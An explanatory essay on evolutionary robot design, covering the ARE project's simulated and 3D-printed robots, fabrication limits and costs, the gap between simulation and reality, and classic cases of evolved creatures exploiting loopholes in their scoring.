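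In *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity*, Le Goff, Smith and Hart (2026) used the same kind of controller to test 10,000 bodies per run. They replaced the CPPN that generates the skeleton with a geometric formula that has eight adjustable numbers for each quarter of the body, because CPPNs tend to favour certain shapes. They also kept an archive of the best robot for each combination of wheels, joints, sensors and skeleton dimensions, and drew parents from it at random.

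On the flat floor, the original method produced an average of 484 distinct designs per run. The new formula raised this to 1,827, and adding the archive raised it to 3,881. The best robots explored about as much of the arena in every version, but the archive spread the search over more designs, and fewer robots performed close to the best.

### How far the counts predict a body

The 2026 study had thousands of designs to choose from, and the bodies of its best robots depended on the floor. The team examined the top 100 robots from each of 20 runs. On the flat floor, most had wheels and no more than one limb, while on a floor with cracks, most had one to three limbs. The pattern held for both ways of generating the skeleton. Given these results and the archive study, wheels and few joints are a safe guess for a flat floor.

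The exact body type is harder to predict. In Hard Race, a prediction of the most common winner would have been correct in half of the NIPES runs and in none of the random-sampling runs. The sensor results suggest that a detail as small as whether the beacon moves also matters.

Correctly guessing the type of robot would still leave its skeleton and the placement of its parts unknown. Behaviour also varied in the 2024 exploration experiments, where Le Goff and colleagues traced the paths of the 20 best robots from each run. Wheeled robots tended to move smoothly and legged ones erratically, but in some runs the best robots had similar bodies and took widely different routes through the arena.

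## Physical robots, surprising designs and prediction

The counts of winning bodies come from simulation, where a body can have a shape that no machine could make. ARE also built physical robots, and its engineers found that printing, wiring and the gaps between floor tiles changed which bodies did well.

### From genome to robot

A 3D printer can make almost any shape in plastic, but it cannot make motors, batteries or circuit boards. ARE robots therefore have two kinds of parts, as Hale, Angus and colleagues explain in *Hardware Design for Autonomous Robot Evolution*. The printer makes a new skeleton for every robot, and the other parts are prepared modules that the team calls organs. These include a head containing the battery and a small computer, as well as wheels, joints, sensors and casters. People build the organs by hand and reuse them in later robots.

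*Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (Angus, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) describes how the fabricator, RoboFab, assembles a robot. A robot arm pushes the head into the plastic skeleton while it is still stuck to the printer, then uses the head as a handle to pull the skeleton free and set it on a stand. The arm clips each organ onto a printed mount, draws a coiled cable out of the organ and plugs it into the head. The finished robot receives its controller wirelessly. In an earlier demonstration in *The ARE Robot Fabricator* (Hale, Buchanan and colleagues), people still had to carry the skeleton to the assembly area and fit the wheels.

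The arm has no camera and picks up parts from fixed positions. *Towards a Unified Framework for Software-Hardware Integration in Evolutionary Robotics* (Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues, 2024) reports that 11 of 20 assemblies went without a fault. In four cases the gripper failed to grasp a part, usually because a person had put it in the wrong place, and three more assemblies failed because a cable did not connect properly. Somebody has to watch the assembly because one missed step can ruin all the later ones.

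### Designs that no machine can build

When the team evolved simulated robots for distance travelled without considering whether they could be manufactured, some had overlapping parts, more organs than the laboratory owned, or skeletons too big for the printer. ARE first used a viability test that gave such robots a fitness of zero. Angus and colleagues found that this eliminated a large share of the population and ended many family lines, so the few that remained could take over.

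The other remedy was repair, in which the program removes loose plastic, awkward overhangs and any organs that the arm could not attach. More families survive, but the link between genome and body weakens. A small mutation may change nothing, because the repair undoes it, or may change a great deal, which makes it hard to improve a good robot by small steps. In *Bootstrapping artificial evolution to design robots for autonomous fabrication*, Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues (2020) instead started evolution from a varied collection of robots that the fabricator could already build. On a maze task, evolution converged faster than it did from random starting robots, and on some tasks performance also improved.

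Removing parts can unintentionally bias evolution. In one early simulation, a search for varied bodies should have used every type of organ equally, yet wheels were scarce. Hale, Angus and colleagues traced the shortage to a clip set at right angles to the wheel. In that position, the wheel often collided with the skeleton, so the program removed it. After the researchers moved the clip, wheels became more common.

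Manufacturing limits also made the bodies easier to predict. The print bed is 28 cm wide and the base that holds the head takes up 13 cm, leaving about 7.5 cm on each side. The underside must be flat, because the printer builds upwards from a flat plate, and nothing may block the arm from above. The program also puts a ring of plastic around every head so that organs always have somewhere to attach. Together, these rules produced many flat, ring-shaped robots. Angus and colleagues had expected printing to allow a very wide range of shapes, but it ruled out changes to the underside, where they could be most useful to a ground robot.

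An engineer can work out other limits on paper. Each cable in a limb has a resistance of about 1 ohm, so it loses 1 volt for every amp it carries, and a joint's electronics may fail if more than about 2 volts are lost along the way. In a limb with two joints, the first cable carries the current for both joints and the second cable carries only the outer joint's current:

voltage lost = (I₁ + I₂) × 1 Ω + I₂ × 1 Ω = (I₁ + 2I₂) × 1 Ω

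Here I₁ is the inner joint's current and I₂ is the outer joint's. If the inner joint draws 1 amp, the outer joint can draw only half an amp. ARE limited limbs to two joints, so one could predict without an experiment that its physical robots would not be snake-like.

### The price of a body

In simulation, the archive method solved the light-seeking task in the open arena after about four generations of 25 robots, or 100 bodies. At ARE's upper figure of six hours per robot, building them one after another would take 600 hours, or 25 days nonstop. Buchanan and colleagues measured somewhat shorter times in 2024. Printing took four hours and three minutes on average, the print bed needed about 25 minutes to cool, and the arm attached the parts in three to six minutes. At roughly four and a half hours per robot, 100 bodies would still take about 19 days.

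No laboratory works around the clock, so Buchanan and colleagues also estimated how long production would take in practice.

| Robots needed | One fabricator, one printer (2 a day) | One fabricator, three printers (6 a day) | Two fabricators, three printers each (12 a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 weeks | 1 week | 4 days |
| 100 | 10 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 1,000 | 23 months | 9 months | 4 months |

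These estimates assume that assembly never fails, and they leave out learning. With 200 evaluations of 30 seconds each, learning would add 100 minutes per robot, or five hours if every controller were tested with three beacon positions.

Repeating an experiment in hardware is harder still. In the archive study, Le Goff and colleagues did 20 exploration runs of 500 bodies each, or 10,000 bodies, for one version of the algorithm. One fabricator with one printer, making ten robots a week, would need about 19 years to build that many. Researchers can therefore count which bodies tend to win in simulation, but not with physical robots like ARE's.

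### Twenty physical robots

ARE's hardware experiment alternated four rounds of simulation with four rounds of building. In each round, ten separate simulated populations produced a total of 500 robots. The team chose five for their fitness and the novelty of their bodies, built them, and put them in a two-metre arena with barriers and a floor of 64 tiles. The task was to visit as many tiles as possible.

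Each physical robot ran ten trials with the controller it had learned in simulation. It then tried 80 random variations on that controller, and the best of these ran ten more times to give the robot's fitness. The team ranked the five robots by fitness and by how varied their mutated offspring would be, then used mutated copies of the top four to start the next round's simulated populations.

Scores with controllers taken unchanged from simulation rose from the first round to the second, then fell in the third. Buchanan and colleagues suggest that the simulated populations may have drifted towards bodies that transferred badly to hardware, perhaps ones that were good at learning. They saw an overall upward trend when they compared robots of the same rank across rounds, such as the best with the best. But this was one experiment with five robots per round, and it had no comparison run without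 the physical tests. Another 500 simulated robots came between each set of physical robots and the next, so any improvement could have come from simulation alone.

ARE has not reported full physical evolution, in which a population of built robots breeds over many generations. Some of its built robots passed on their genomes, but only to simulated offspring, from which the team picked the next five to build. Buchanan and colleagues write that near-complete independence from human help is not yet feasible. Angus and colleagues present the hardware as a source of lessons rather than a successful system for others to copy.

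Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida had come closer in 2015 with much simpler robots. Their robot arm built robots by gluing cubes together and tested ten of them in each generation. Performance improved over the ten generations. The cubes had one type of motor and no sensors.

### Wheels, legs and the gaps between tiles

Buchanan and colleagues examined six evolved robots with different combinations of parts to measure the difference between simulation and reality. In simulation the robots were almost equal, each visiting between 14 and 18 tiles. On the real floor, when all used their simulation controllers, legged robots did better on average than wheeled ones because the wheels caught on the edges of the tiles. The legged robots were less consistent from trial to trial, however.

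The team then tried 100 variations of each robot's controller and retested the best one ten times. All six robots improved, and those with wheels seemed to improve most. Selection would therefore probably favour legs if fitness were measured before learning, and wheels if it were measured afterwards. Six robots are too few to settle this, but the results are direct physical evidence for the argument that a new body needs practice before it is evaluated.

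The ridges between the tiles of the laboratory floor were enough to stop a wheel, even though the floor was flat by ordinary standards. This weakens the prediction, based on simulations, that robots with wheels and few joints will usually do best on flat floors.

The same gaps helped another robot. Angus and colleagues describe one that drives straight even though it has two wheels on one side and four casters on the other, because the casters catch between the tiles. A second robot can lean either way but works best when it leans left, and if it tips to the right, bumping into a gap sends it back. A third has a plastic wedge that slides it around the corners of obstacles, so it does not have to detect them.

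Buchanan and colleagues expect robots with sensors to transfer better from simulation to hardware, because feedback lets them correct their course. If they are right, the robots without sensors that did well at finding a fixed beacon in simulation would be poor candidates for construction.

Results from hardware can also improve the simulator. Kriegman and colleagues evolved designs for biological organisms, built the best ones, corrected the simulation's constraints by hand and evolved again. According to Buchanan and colleagues, the second batch behaved more like its simulated counterparts than the first did.

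### What Hart says designers cannot foresee

Hart's 2021 TED talk on these ideas has over 1.8 million views, according to Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 120* (2025), which introduces an interview with her. In an article for The Conversation, she argues that a designer cannot know what shape and size a robot for another planet should be, whether it should crawl or walk, what tools it will need, or how it could survive extremes of pressure, temperature and chemical corrosion. She calls this "an impossible brainteaser for humans" that nature has already solved. She gives satellite antennas as one example of what artificial evolution has designed.

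This claim is about the right design for an unfamiliar place. Evolution's results may still be predictable in a familiar one, where researchers can run the experiment many times and count which designs win. Winfield made a stronger claim, that the ARE researchers had no idea what their robots would look like, but the ring-shaped robots are evidence against it.

In their joint papers, Hart and the hardware team treat surprising designs as a benefit. Hale, Angus and colleagues object to robots that can only adjust a few dimensions, such as leg length, because this probably gives up a key advantage of evolution, the chance of "unforeseen and surprising solutions". The earlier fabricator paper starts from the need to build robots whose designs can't be known in advance. Hale and colleagues also keep all production in a single facility so that people can stop evolution if they think it necessary.

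So far, the physical robots have only occasionally fulfilled that hope. Angus and colleagues describe the plastic wedge as a rare case of a new skeleton shape with a useful function, and say that evolution could use only a small fraction of what printing might offer.

### Robots that fell, somersaulted and vibrated

Researchers in the field have long told each other stories about evolution producing unexpected results. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which Le Goff co-authored, collects 32 of these stories firsthand. It defines a surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, whether the expectation came from intuition, experience or theory.

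In one of the oldest stories, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He rewarded their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like movement. Early attempts produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. Falling turns height into speed, so the score measured their speed accurately, but none of them had learned to walk. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

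Peter Krcah ran into a similar problem when he evolved creatures to jump. He first rewarded the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that stood still. He then changed the score to the height gained by whichever block had started closest to the ground, and some creatures scored almost ten times better. When Krcah watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long thin pole. The creature scored well without jumping, by kicking its foot off the ground and toppling head first so that the foot swung high into the air.

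The problem with Cheney and colleagues' soft robots was in the simulator. To save computing time, it used larger time steps when a robot had fewer cells. Evolution reduced some bodies to only a few cells, and the steps became so large that the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with an upward force. This error added energy that made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

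Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Because people submitted runs that had surprised them, the collection cannot show how often surprises happen. Lehman and colleagues suggest that the most common kind of surprise is probably a mismatch between what experimenters reward and what they want, but this is an impression rather than a count. They also ask readers to allow for hindsight, since a story can seem less surprising once explained.

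One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible. Anyone who rewards height now knows to check for towers, however rare they are. An anecdote is more useful if it explains how the failure happened, because other researchers then know where to look in their own experiments.

### Three sources of surprise

These cases and ARE's results surprised people for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

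Some surprises come from chance. Starting genomes and mutations are random, so two runs with identical settings can end with different bodies. In Hard Race, for example, a forecaster could estimate each type's odds of winning, but could not confidently predict which type would win the next run. More runs would only make the estimated odds more accurate.

Other surprises occur when the score rewards something the experimenter did not intend. Examples include Sims's falling creatures, Krcah's somersaulting ones and ARE's light-seeking robots without sensors. Repeating the experiment will not remove the problem, and a longer search may make it worse by allowing more time for designs that exploit the loophole to evolve. Thinking carefully about the score can help, since an experimenter could foresee that a robot does not need a sensor to reach a beacon in a fixed place. But this does not always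 prevent the problem, as Krcah had already corrected his score once when the somersaults appeared.

The third source is the difference between simulation and reality. A simulator may give a high score to an impossible design, as happened with the vibrating robots and with an ARE robot whose overlapping parts scored well because of a bug. It may also overrate a possible design because it leaves out something that matters, such as the edge of a tile. Running the simulation again repeats the error, so somebody has to improve the simulator or build the robot.

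The same experiment can involve more than one source. Krcah's first score always had the loophole, but static towers appeared only occasionally, so which runs exploited it depended on chance.

A robot that exploits a loophole or a simulator bug scores well, so the exploit can't be detected from a high score. Krcah discovered the somersaults by watching his creatures move. In The Conversation, Hart argues that evolving useful robots for distant planets will mean removing people from the process. Nobody would then be there to notice that a robot had scored well by falling over.
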